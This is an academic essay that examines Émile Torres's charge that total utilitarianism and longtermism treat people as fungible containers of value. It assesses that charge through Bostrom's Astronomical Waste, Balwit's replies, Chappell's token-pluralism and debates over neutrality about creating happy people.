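# Torres's objection that total utilitarianism and longtermism treat people as containers of value

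## What Torres argued, and against which view

Total utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. Wellbeing means how good a life is for the person living it, and many utilitarians identify it with pleasure and the absence of pain. We can raise the sum by making lives better or by adding lives worth living. Suppose one world has a billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another has two billion people with a wellbeing of 6 each. A total utilitarian prefers the second world because its total is 12 billion rather than 10 billion, even though everyone in it is worse off than the people in the first. An average utilitarian, who compares wellbeing per person, prefers the first.

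Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of our key moral priorities. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit (2021) bases it on three ideas: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what we do now can affect how well their lives go. Strong longtermism is the stronger claim that far-future effects matter most in our most important choices. Many longtermists prioritize existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, because no later generation could reverse the loss.

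Émile P. Torres is a philosopher and historian who works on threats to human survival and once accepted much of the longtermist outlook. (Torres published as Phil Torres in 2021 and uses "they".) In essays from 2021 and 2022, they argued that longtermism inherits from total utilitarianism the view that people are containers of value, who matter only because wellbeing occurs in them. On this view people are fungible, meaning that one can be replaced by an equivalent without any loss that matters, as one banknote can be replaced by another. Failing to create a happy person would then be as bad as losing an existing one, and Torres thinks no sound moral view could imply that.

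### The paper Torres attacks

Much of the objection concerns *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could sustain a very large population of happy people in the reachable part of the universe. On his view, each year of delay in developing that technology is a loss, because people who would have had worthwhile lives never exist.

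Torres gave the fullest account of the paper in a July 2022 Salon essay, *How Elon Musk sees the future*. In the paper, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of some 1,500 galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10^23 biological humans per century. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers powered by stars, it could hold at least 10^38 per century, and each second of delay would forgo about 10^29 potential lives. For comparison, Torres puts the number of humans who have ever lived at about 117 billion, or roughly 10^11.

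Torres draws two conclusions from these figures: that we have an obligation to colonise space as soon as possible and, more important, that we must reduce existential risk. The first misreads Bostrom, who concluded in his abstract that "standard utilitarians" should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the whole, whereas one additional percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of ten million years. Torres does rank colonisation below existential risk, as a fifth priority after Bostrom's first four, so the misreading is one of emphasis. The container objection survives it because nearly all of the waste, whether from delay or extinction, consists of people who never come to exist, and Torres denies that their absence is a loss.

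### The essays in order

Torres had already criticised longtermism in a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, whose title quotes Bostrom's description of past catastrophes. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denied that they applied to newer versions of longtermism, such as those of the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The question of which version Torres was attacking came up again with every later essay.

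In July 2021 Torres published *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* in Current Affairs, an American magazine, and argued mostly from numerical examples. In the first, someone can either lift a billion living people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 percent of Bostrom's 10^23 future people. That percentage is ten billion people, so a longtermist who compares only the number of people helped must choose them. The second uses a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. If 10^14 lives are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that cuts the risk by that amount and a button that saves a million lives, and says they would have to flip a coin, because they see no basic moral difference between saving people and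 creating them. The rest of the essay is largely about the consequences Torres attributes to longtermism: neglect of climate change and global poverty, and an excuse for atrocities.

The second essay, *Why longtermism is the world's most dangerous secular credo*, appeared in the magazine Aeon in October 2021. As Balwit quotes it, Torres divided what longtermists mean by humanity's "long-term potential" into three components: transhumanism, the project of re-engineering human bodies and minds with technology; expansion into space; and a moral view "closely associated with" total utilitarianism. Torres also compared imaginary populations of different sizes to discredit the total view. The essay matters to the container objection because its account of "potential" ties longtermism to total utilitarianism. If our potential consists partly in the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, then an existential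 risk is by definition a threat to that sum.

Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, answered both essays in December 2021 on the discussion forum of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. In January 2022 Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, reproduced much of Balwit's text with comments between the paragraphs. Torres makes the charge explicit there, writing that to say the loss of a current life is morally no different from the failure of a happy person to be born "makes sense if we're just fungible value containers". Torres also argues that Balwit's definition of longtermism conflates two claims. Torres accepts the first, that if people exist in 5,000 years, their lives matter as much as ours and we should not leave them our nuclear waste, but rejects the second, that we must bring as many happy people as possible into existence.

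Torres then published three essays in the online magazine Salon in 2022. *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*, published on 30 April, does not use the word "container" but compares longtermists to a corporation. To maximise profit, a corporation looks after its employees' mental health because healthy people are more productive, not because it values them as ends in themselves. Longtermists, on Torres's account, want to maximise "happy people", and would likewise help people alive today only so far as this ensures that the future ones exist.

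The essay of 17 July contains the fullest statement of the objection. Torres writes that standard utilitarians see people as "nothing more than the 'containers' or 'vessels' of value", who matter only as a means for value to exist. Torres answers that people are ends in themselves, each unique and valuable for their own sake. *Understanding "longtermism"* (Torres 2022), the last of the three, published on 20 August, defines longtermism as a quasi-religious worldview on which one of our most important obligations is to bring as many digital people as possible into existence. It then discusses the people who shaped the doctrine, beginning with Bostrom. Few longtermists would accept that definition, which is much narrower than Balwit's because it makes creating people part of what the word means.

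Torres's emphasis shifted in later statements. In a May 2023 interview, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that one need not be a utilitarian to be an effective altruist, though utilitarianism has heavily influenced the movement. With the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including longtermism; Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. By November 2025, when Jacobin (2025) presented Torres's views, the main target was technology billionaires' hope that digital posthumans will replace human beings. This complaint differs from the one about unborn people, but the container idea would connect them, because if a person matters only for the wellbeing they hold, a digital mind that holds more of it is a suitable replacement.

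### The argument in premises

Torres never sets out the objection as a formal argument. The reconstruction below draws on the reply to Balwit and the Salon essay of 17 July.

1. Total utilitarians value the sum of wellbeing.
2. So, on their view, persons matter only as containers of wellbeing, and are fungible.
3. So, on their view, a death and a non-birth are equally bad if the lives lost are of equal value.
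4. The case for longtermism rests on total utilitarianism.
5. But persons are ends in themselves.

Therefore the case for longtermism fails.

Premise 5 contradicts the view of persons that premise 2 attributes to total utilitarianism. If premise 2 describes the theory correctly, the theory is false, and by premise 4 the case for longtermism also fails. John Rawls and Peter Singer discussed versions of the complaint in premise 2 decades before Torres did.

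Torres bases a second objection on premise 3. Setting aside the grief and other harms to survivors, Torres says, a total utilitarian must hold that the death of your best friend is no worse than the non-birth of a merely possible person called Jack. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to reject the theory, whatever they think about ends and means. Torres attributes the view to Bostrom on the basis of a passage in Singer's 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*. Singer quotes Bostrom asking readers to assume that a life's value does not depend on "whether it already exists or is yet to be brought into existence". Singer infers that, for lives of the same quality and length, a death loses no more value than a failure to conceive a child. The inference is sound, but Bostrom presented his claim in that passage as an assumption.

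In the list, premise 3 follows from premise 2, but it does not depend on premise 2. If only the sum counts, two events that reduce the sum by the same amount are equally bad, whether or not "container" is a fair name for a person. A utilitarian could therefore reject the metaphor and still have to address the case of Jack. Conversely, someone could show that creating a person matters less than saving one without settling what in a person has value.

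Torres frames the disagreement behind premises 2 and 5 by asking Balwit whether we should exist for the sake of maximising value, or value should exist for the sake of benefiting people. On the first answer, value is what matters fundamentally, and a person is worth having because value cannot occur without someone to experience it. On the second, people matter fundamentally, and pleasure, love or a good meal is valuable because it is good for them. Torres gives the second answer and attributes the first to total utilitarians, along with the corollary that a person's death would improve the world if their wellbeing were negative.

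On the first answer, that people exist for the sake of value, lifeless galaxies are a wasted opportunity; on the second, that value exists for the sake of people, nobody is there to be deprived of anything. Balwit would reject the first answer as a description of utilitarians. She writes that utilitarianism recognises no value outside the lives of experiencing beings and is in that respect humanistic. Her point does not quite settle the question, since someone who sees people as containers of value also holds that value occurs only in lives.

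### The evidence from Bostrom's own words

In the July 2022 essay, Torres writes that on this view people are value-containers "and that's it", and that Bostrom himself suggests this in several papers. They cite two passages. According to Torres, Bostrom describes people in "Astronomical Waste" as mere "value-structures", where "structures" can be taken to mean "containers". Torres added the word "mere". Bostrom's sentence is about wasted energy that an advanced civilisation could have used "to create value-structures, such as sentient beings living worthwhile lives". It gives sentient beings as one example of something that has value or produces it. The phrase is cold and fits the container view, but it also fits the view that such beings are valuable for their own sake.

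The other text is "Letter from Utopia", in which Bostrom writes as an immortal, superintelligent posthuman addressing present-day humans. The letter-writer wishes to share one second of conscious life with the reader but cannot: "Your container could not hold even a small splash of my joy". Torres italicises the word "container". In context, it refers to the limited capacity of a human body and brain. The line is about how much a person can feel, and it does not settle whether the person matters apart from the feeling. The speaker is also a fictional character. Balwit says that the letter is a speculative and inspirational picture of what the future might hold, not a blueprint for it.

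So neither passage establishes that Bostrom regards persons only as containers. The calculation in "Astronomical Waste" is better evidence for Torres, because it adds possible lives to the total on the same terms as actual ones.

### The dispute over selective quotation

Balwit's best-known example of selective quotation comes from the Current Affairs essay, where Torres quoted Bostrom as holding that "priority number one, two, three, and four should … be to reduce existential risk". Balwit objected that the sentence begins "for standard utilitarians", and that Bostrom was working out what follows from an ethical theory he does not hold. She added that he is not even a consequentialist, that is, he does not judge acts only by the value of their outcomes.

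She was right about the wording. In the Salon essay of July 2022, Torres printed the sentence with its opening and with the word "consequently", which the earlier quotation had replaced with three dots. Both omissions had removed signs that Bostrom was deriving a result from a theory.

Torres had replied in January that they were criticising the view Bostrom articulates, not Bostrom himself, and that Singer talks about "Bostrom's view" in the same way. They added that it does not much matter whether Bostrom is a consequentialist, and that a person can be one while denying it. This is a fair defence of arguing against a position that someone has only explored, but Torres did not keep to it. Their July 2022 remark that "Bostrom himself suggests" the container view is a claim about what Bostrom thinks, and it needs better support than the two passages above.

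Balwit also points out that Torres quotes Bostrom calling a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next line, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Torres answers that this concession does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's writings, whereas Bostrom relies heavily on the concept of existential risk. Balwit also criticises Torres's use of three sentences from a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because of the effects on later generations. Torres kept the qualifier "other things being equal", but Balwit objects that Beckstead gives both lives the same intrinsic value, and that other things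 are not equal, since donations do more good in poor countries. Torres thinks a theory is mistaken if it favours the rich even in principle.

The missing phrase about standard utilitarians matters more to the container objection than these other cases do. Restoring it doesn't weaken Torres's objection to total utilitarianism, since standard utilitarians hold the theory being criticized, but it considerably weakens the objection to longtermism. Bostrom's full sentence makes reducing existential risk the top priority only for those who accept the theory, so premise 4, that longtermism rests on the theory, needs separate support.

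Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith telling an effective altruism conference that "the simplest argument for the long-term future" is available to a hedonistic total utilitarian. They add that a follower of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which acts are wrong if others could reasonably reject the principles behind them, would see nothing wrong if possible lives never begin. But there may be other arguments, even if this is the simplest. Balwit took Torres to be saying that all longtermists are utilitarians, and answered that neither she nor Bostrom is. A commenter under her post thought she had misread the Aeon essay, in which Torres called the effective altruism movement "deeply utilitarian, at least in practice".

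## Are persons interchangeable on a utilitarian view?

Premise 2, that total utilitarians treat persons as interchangeable containers, draws on complaints by several earlier philosophers, some of which have nothing to do with creating people.

### Rawls, Singer and Regan

The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to treat a society like a single person. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarians likewise accept a loss to one member of society whenever other members gain more. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and satisfies them as fully as possible. Rawls objected that this fuses many people into one, and that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". His complaint,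 now known as the separateness of persons objection, is that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, even though a later gain can make up for an earlier loss within a single life.

Rawls was mainly worried about liberty. If only the sum matters, a greater good shared by many could in principle justify violating the freedom of a few. He accepted that in a reasonably advanced society such violations would seldom produce the largest sum, but he did not think people's rights should depend on that.

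Rawls also used the container image. Makoto Ikeda (2010), in a Japanese paper on Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, traces it to Rawls's *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975). On this account, the utilitarian sees each person as a mere container waiting for the impartial spectator to hand out satisfactions by whatever rule makes the total largest. Ikeda takes the underlying complaint to be about justification, specifically that each member of a society is entitled to reasons they could accept from their own point of view.

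Only people who exist at some time can be owed such reasons. The losers in Rawls's objection are members of a society who give something up so that other members can have more. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody has given anything up for the couple's benefit. The separateness of persons therefore doesn't settle whether the couple had a reason to have the child. Someone could accept everything Rawls wrote about it and still think a larger happy population is better than a smaller one.

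Rawls argued separately that if average wellbeing falls slowly enough as numbers rise, the total principle favours letting the population grow indefinitely, however low the average becomes. He thought people choosing principles for their own society would prefer the average principle to the total one.

Rawls also rejected the average principle. Its defenders imagine someone choosing a society who has an equal chance of being anyone in it. They argue that this person would want the highest average utility. Rawls replied that such a chooser must be ready to adopt anybody's aims, and so can have no fundamental aims of their own to protect. He called these choosers "bare-persons", and they look much like containers. Average utilitarians have no reason to add people merely to increase the sum, so they can avoid Rawls's complaint about population size, but they still face his complaint about persons.

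Peter Singer's version is closer to Torres's. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer, himself a utilitarian, wrote that on the total version of the theory it is as if sentient beings were "receptacles of something valuable". In his image, breaking a receptacle does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. The other receptacle could be a new being, so this image does apply to creating people. Richard Yetter Chappell quotes the passage in *Value Receptacles* (2015), a detailed defence of utilitarianism against the charge that it treats people as receptacles.

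Tom Regan used the image as an objection to utilitarianism. Regan (1985) wrote in *The Case for Animal Rights* that, for a utilitarian, you and I are like a cup that holds sweet and bitter liquids, and only the liquids have value. Regan proposed instead that all individuals have equal inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anyone else. Torres's claim that people are ends in themselves is very similar.

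Regan raises a second objection in the same essay, about what utilitarians would have us do. He imagines a rich, sour and elderly Aunt Bea, who wants to go on living and whose money he will inherit. He could have her killed without being caught and give a large share of the money to a children's hospital. If the children's gains exceed her loss, a utilitarian who adds them up must conclude that killing her is a duty. This objection does not depend on the cup analogy, because someone could believe that Aunt Bea has great value in her own right and still think that the value of many children outweighs it.

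### Pleasure as such, or pleasure because it is good for someone

Chappell's defence starts from the question of why a utilitarian would want to relieve pain. Suppose Bob is in agony. One kind of utilitarian would relieve it because the world should contain as little agony as possible and some of that agony is in Bob. The benefit to Bob is a side effect. Chappell calls this view utility fundamentalism and finds it perverse. A welfarist utilitarian would relieve the agony because it is bad for Bob. On the welfarist view, pleasure is good and pain is bad because of how they affect the individuals who experience them.

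Both utilitarians will normally help Bob, so Chappell distinguishes them with an odd case in which each becomes convinced that a certain pain is good for Bob in itself. It doesn't matter whether this is really possible, as long as they believe it. The welfarist no longer sees any reason to remove the pain for its own sake. The utility fundamentalist still wants it gone, because she "cares about experiences, not experiencers".

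A welfarist can therefore agree with Torres that value exists for the sake of people and still be a utilitarian, so Torres is wrong to attribute the opposite view to utilitarians in general. Torres did not invent that view, though. Singer wrote in the same edition of *Practical Ethics* that total utilitarians regard sentient beings as valuable only insofar as they make valuable experiences possible, which is almost exactly utility fundamentalism.

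### One dose of anti-venom

Welfarism does not fully answer the charge of interchangeability. Someone could care about pleasure only because it is good for people and still not care which people get it. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) distinguish this worry about fungibility from the claim that one person's gain cannot compensate another person, and from the intuition that we should not add up harms across people.

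In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell illustrates the worry with Connie the Consequentialist, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough anti-venom for one. The total value will be the same whichever she saves. Looking at their pleading faces, she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. She does nothing wrong in saving either victim, but Chappell thinks her indifference is a deep moral mistake. She ought to feel torn, because each victim gives her a separate reason to act and she can act on only one.

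Indifference between two things is appropriate when we want them only as a means to something else. A thirsty person doesn't mind if someone swaps their glass of water for an identical one. Indifference can also be appropriate when the means is part of the end. Chappell would not care whether he got a massage of his left foot or an equally pleasant one of his right, because he wants pleasure of that kind and either massage would supply some. Choosing between saving a great painting and saving an equally great sculpture is different, because each is worth keeping in its own right and losing either would be a distinct loss.

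Connie treats people's welfare as Chappell treats the massages. She is a token-monist. A token is a particular instance of a kind, and Connie thinks only one token, the total, is valuable for its own sake, while each person's welfare matters only as a part of it. Chappell agrees with the critics that this view neglects the separateness of persons. He recommends token-pluralism, on which your welfare, Bob's and Sally's are distinct final values, each worth wanting for its own sake, though they are of the same kind and have equal weight.

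Suppose that only one of two people, Ann and Ben, can be saved, and that each would have a further 50 units of wellbeing if rescued. The token-monist ultimately wants only the largest total, and either rescue satisfies that desire equally well. The token-pluralist wants Ann's welfare and Ben's welfare equally strongly, as two separate desires, and must leave one unsatisfied. If Ben would have 51 units, both utilitarians save him. The monist has no more to regret than someone who has spent $5 to earn $10. The pluralist still regrets Ann's death for her sake, because Ben's benefit outweighs her loss without cancelling it, and so does not treat the two people as interchangeable.

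### Lazar's objections

Both utilitarians make the same choice in every such case. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's first objection, that token-monism is a straw man. Lazar argued that aggregate wellbeing just is the wellbeing of individuals taken together, so nobody can value the whole for its own sake and the parts only as means. Chappell replied that people do want some goods, such as massages, in general without caring about the particular instances, as their indifference shows when they have to choose between them. This seems right. Torres's objection also depends on token-monism being coherent, because otherwise no utilitarian could hold the view of persons that premise 2 describes.

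Lazar's second objection was that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do, not our attitudes. He imagined the manager of a nature reserve who has to cull some kangaroos so that the rest do not starve. Lazar thought the cull defensible, because kangaroos lack the moral status of humans and we may treat them as mere sites where value occurs. Yet he also thought it would be callous to feel no ambivalence about it. He concluded that ambivalence is not what distinguishes respect for separate persons. Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, replied that if each kangaroo's death remains regrettable despite the benefit to the others, the manager is not treating kangaroos as mere sites.

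Lazar also pointed out that costs and benefits are often not fungible even within one life. He gets up at all hours to house-train his Labrador, and the later benefit justifies the lost sleep without cancelling it. If so, fungibility cannot explain Rawls's original contrast between trade-offs across people and trade-offs within a life. Chappell doubted the example. He thinks that if we had one pill and two equal headaches, one today and one tomorrow, we should be indifferent about which to treat. But he conceded that someone who gives up art to become a human rights lawyer may reasonably regret the lost creative life, and that the contrast between one life and several "should not be overblown". This concession doesn't undermine his account of fungibility, but it means the account fits what Rawls had in mind less closely.

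The published version of Lazar's paper, *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019), contains a more damaging point. Lazar argues that a person can matter non-instrumentally and still matter only to the extent that their wellbeing is at stake. Such a person is "a cell in a spreadsheet", and nothing about them counts except what they add to the sum. Lazar thinks people also matter unconditionally. Suppose two people are crossing a desert and the thirstier one gives the last of the water to the other. The outcome is worse than if the thirstier one had drunk it, but Lazar holds that people may make such sacrifices. He also argues that no one is required to accept a loss of X merely so that someone else can gain X + 1, and that others may not impose that loss on them.

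Token-pluralists value each person's well-being separately, but they still add up these values to decide what to do. Regan could object that they value the liquid in each cup separately while still treating the cups as worthless. Chappell can partly answer this, since a welfarist values Bob's happiness for Bob's sake. He also warns critics against defining respect for separate persons as a set of rights that no greater good can override, because utilitarians reject such rights. A critic has to show why valuing people properly requires them. Lazar argues that his account explains a lot at once, including limits on harming people and the possibility of going beyond the call of duty. That is a reason to prefer his theory to utilitarianism, but it does not show that utilitarians value people only as means.

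Chappell has since argued that the separateness of persons supports adding up harms and benefits across people. In *Separate people have independent value*, he writes that only views on which torturing five people is five times as bad as torturing one fully respect that separateness. If each victim matters separately, torturing the fifth should add as much harm to the total as torturing the first.

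Part of Torres's objection survives. A utilitarian does not have to see people as "nothing more than" containers, in the Salon essay's words. But Torres mostly objects to what utilitarians would do, and token-pluralists would do the same things. If killing Aunt Bea would increase total welfare, a token-pluralist would still kill her, though with regret. Anyone who thinks this is as bad as killing her without regret is objecting to weighing one person's good against another's. That objection needs a separate defence, because the container metaphor no longer supports it.

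### People who may never exist

Token-pluralism requires a separate concern for each person, which is hard to have for people we know nothing about. Chappell gives the example of a utilitarian who has never heard of a man named Harry. She can't want Harry's welfare in particular, so she relies instead on a general concern for everyone unknown to her. Chappell regards this general concern as a placeholder for the concern she would have for Harry for his own sake if she knew more. The same reasoning should cover people who will be born whatever we do, since they too will be particular people, though we can't identify them yet.

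It does not cover people who may never exist. Chappell admits that if nobody comes to exist, there is no particular person, known or unknown, to care about and "no valuable entity for us to respect". No reason can come from the non-existent person, so our concern must be in a sense impersonal. This admission matters to the dispute about longtermism because nearly all the lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people whose existence depends on what others do.

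Chappell tries to show that even merely possible people need not be wholly interchangeable. Someone might want Bill to have a happy child and also want Max to have one. She perhaps cannot want this for the children's sakes, especially if they never exist, but she can want it "for the sake of the world". She can also keep the two wishes distinct, regretting that Max has no child even if she is glad that Bill has one. An objector might answer that she is really thinking of Bill and Max, who do exist. When we ask whether the hundredth child born in 2500 should be a boy or a girl, indifference seems the only sensible response. Chappell is not sure, because we may just be failing to imagine how much difference it makes which individual exists. But if merely possible people are fungible, he says, this is a limit on every moral theory and not a fault of utilitarianism. Utilitarians need only avoid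 treating people who actually exist as fungible too.

He is right that no theory can give us a particular person to care about when there isn't one. But theories differ in how much they rely on the impersonal concern that remains. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, may see no reason to create happy people, and so needs no impersonal concern to explain one. A total utilitarian does see a reason, and must hold that it is as strong as the reason to give an existing person the same amount of wellbeing. If we act on that reason for the sake of the world and not the child, we are doing something close to what Torres accuses total utilitarians of, which is creating people so that there will be more value.

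This charge is weaker than it sounds. Treating one merely possible child as replaceable by another disrespects nobody, since neither exists, and whichever child is born can be loved for its own sake afterwards. Torres needs a case in which the interests of an existing person compete with those of a merely possible one. Even there, a token-pluralist doesn't regard the two as interchangeable. She can give their welfare equal weight, but she wants the existing person's welfare for that person's sake and the possible person's only impersonally, so sacrificing the existing person gives her reason for regret that no new life could cancel.

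The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks that respect for separate persons should affect what we choose to do. As Chappell describes the proposal, we can either help Jane, who already exists, or provide a future benefit. In the first version, the benefit would go to Jim, who will exist either way and whose claim competes with Jane's. In the second, the benefit would cause a different, happier person to exist instead of Jim. If we help Jane in the second version, Jim has no complaint, because we could not have made him better off, so Otsuka concludes that helping her is easier to justify than in the first. Chappell accepts that the two versions differ morally, but only in what we should regret, since failing Jim is regrettable for his sake only in the first version. He leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones, but says that welfarists could revise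 their theory of value if we should. This would make existing people's wellbeing count for more than that of people we might create, whereas total utilitarians count both equally.

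## Is creating a happy person as important as saving one?

Leaving aside effects on third parties, premise 3, that total utilitarians must find a death and a non-birth equally bad, holds only when the losses are equal in quality and length. A death at 40 means the loss of only the remaining years, whereas a failure to conceive a child means the loss of a whole life. Suppose your friend would have lived another 40 years at one unit of wellbeing a year. Her death lowers the total by 40 units, and so does not creating a person who would have lived for 40 years at the same level. If the new person would have lived to 80, a total utilitarian must think the non-birth twice as bad as the death, which makes the theory harder to accept than premise 3 suggests.

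### Torres's cases

Torres compares your best friend with Jack, whose life would have begun some twenty years ago if a particular egg and sperm had met. Both cells are long gone, so Jack can never exist. Torres points out that nobody mourns Jack. But most of us also grieve less for a stranger who dies on another continent than for a friend, without thinking that the stranger's life mattered less. A fairer test would therefore compare Jack with a stranger.

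Two other characters, Joey and Suzy, affect only strangers. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will explode in 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. Torres stipulates that the world loses 1,000 units of wellbeing either way. If only the total matters, anyone willing to torture Joey to stop the bomb should be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would be wrong even if torturing Joey were permissible.

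Torres counts the deaths of Joey's victims even though none of them is alive today, so Torres is not discounting people because they live in the future. Torres's point is that Suzy's invention has no victims. But Joey is planning a mass murder, and many people think would-be murderers lose some of their protection against harm. That could explain part of the difference in our reactions.

Torres's trolley case avoids this problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and Torres accepts that we might all divert it. Now suppose the first track is empty, but five people will never be born if the trolley stays on it. Torres thinks Beckstead would still divert it, and finds this unacceptable. Diverting the trolley kills one person in both versions, so a general objection to killing one for the sake of five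 cannot explain why our verdict changes. The change must come from the difference between people who would die and people who would never exist.

The two-button case from Current Affairs sets a million rescues against a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. With 10^14 lives still to come, the expected gain from the extinction button is:

10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6 lives

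That is a million lives for each button, hence the coin flip. But the extinction button has a 99.999999 percent chance of making no difference. Someone who distrusts tiny chances of huge benefits might refuse to press it, and would do so even if the 10^14 people already existed and needed rescuing. To test premise 3, we should replace the extinction button with one that is certain to create a million happy people. Most of us would probably still press the rescue button, and Torres's objection depends on that reaction.

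### Neutrality about creation

Torres's view has a long history. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defended utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. He interpreted the classical principle as "everyone should be as happy as possible", meaning that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible. On this reading, the principle doesn't imply that more people should exist.

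On Narveson's reading of utilitarianism, we have a moral reason to do something only if it would change someone's happiness. When a couple have a happy child, other people may be as happy as before, and the child is not happier than it was before it was born. Narveson compares the couple to a king who promises to greatly increase the general happiness of his subjects, the Fervians, and then annexes a city of blissful Martians. Average happiness in Fervia goes up, but none of the original Fervians has gained anything.

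Narveson later wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". This neutrality means that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better. It follows from a person-affecting view if an outcome can be better for a person only when they exist in both outcomes being compared. Someone who thinks existing can be better for a person than never existing could hold a person-affecting view and still favour creating happy people.

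Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the same intuition in a different way. He holds that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence, and rejects the idea that we should promote wellbeing wherever we can. He compares these reasons to the reason to keep a promise. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help, but you had no reason to make the promise just so you could keep it. In the published version, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Frick presents his theory as a middle way between total utilitarianism and narrow person-affecting views.

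The table compares three acts that each add the same amount to total wellbeing and affect nobody else. The average covers everyone who ever lives, and the person-affecting view is the kind that leads to neutrality.

| Act | Total view | Average view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a million existing people | Better | Better | Better |
| Creating a million happy people | Better, by as much as saving | Better only if the new people are happier than average | Neither better nor worse |
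| Improving the lives of a million people who will exist anyway | Better, by as much as saving | Better | Better |

The three views differ only about creating people. The average view is not much use to Torres, because it makes the value of a new life depend on how happy everyone else is. It even implies that we could improve a world of ten miserable people by adding an eleventh who is slightly less miserable.

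### Why miserable lives count

Nearly everyone thinks that a child's future misery would be a reason not to have the child. Those who deny that its future happiness would be a reason to have it need to explain the difference. MacAskill has argued that any good argument against creating a life of suffering would also be a good argument for creating a flourishing one.

Narveson answers that we comply with a duty to relieve suffering if we relieve it or if nobody suffers. We can break the duty only if someone suffers. A couple who knowingly have a child with a painful, incurable disease have brought about suffering they could have prevented, but nobody is left worse off if a couple decide against having a happy child.

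Narveson's asymmetry depends on starting with duties to prevent and relieve suffering. He noticed that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, almost all parents would break it, since hardly any child will be that happy. He concluded that there is no such duty. Someone who starts instead with reasons to bring about good things will not accept the asymmetry.

Frick's account has a similar weakness. The most we can hope for from a promise, considered in itself, is that nobody breaks it. If new people are like promises, the most we can hope for from a new life is that it doesn't go badly, which seems a strange view of a happy life. Frick does not claim to have a decisive argument against those who treat happiness and misery symmetrically. Bykvist and Campbell criticise his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025) but consider it more plausible than earlier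 ones.

Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, accepts the symmetry and draws the opposite conclusion from MacAskill's. He argues that creating a miserable being is not intrinsically bad either, because the being would not otherwise have been better off. He imagines a sadist offering Billy cash to wave a wand that creates a miserable being on a distant planet. Billy refuses because he doesn't want to harm anyone, but cheerfully agrees when he learns that on this view he would be harming nobody. Bramble says the fault is in Billy's character, since a decent person would mind waving the wand. This is consistent, but it seems to get the explanation backwards, because a decent person's reason for minding is the agony the wand would produce.

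### Broome's argument from inconsistent rankings

The philosopher John Broome finds neutrality intuitive but thinks we have to give it up. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), he points out how much we rely on it. When economists value road safety, they count the benefit to the people saved but ignore the wellbeing of those people's descendants, which would usually be much greater in total.

His argument starts from the idea that neutrality covers a range of lives, from fairly poor to very good. Suppose world A contains four people. World B contains the same four, equally well off, plus Eve, who has a wellbeing of 8. World C is the same as B except that Eve has a wellbeing of 5. If adding Eve at either level is neutral, and "neutral" means that the worlds with and without her are equally good, then B and C are each exactly as good as A, and so as good as each other. But B is better for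 Eve and worse for nobody, so it must be better than C.

A defender of neutrality can reply that A and B are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. That removes the contradiction. Broome then introduces a world, which we can call D, with the same five people as B. In D, Adam, one of the original four, lives to 60 instead of 80, and Eve gains enough to make D better than B. Since B is not worse than A, D cannot be worse than A. Yet D differs from A only in that Adam dies 20 years earlier and Eve exists. Adding Eve was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled out the harm to Adam. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

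Greedy neutrality would have absurd consequences. Broome expects global warming to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and to change how many people ever live. If changes in population can cancel out harms, we may have to conclude that global warming is not bad overall. He therefore rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness and concludes that there can be at most one level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neutral.

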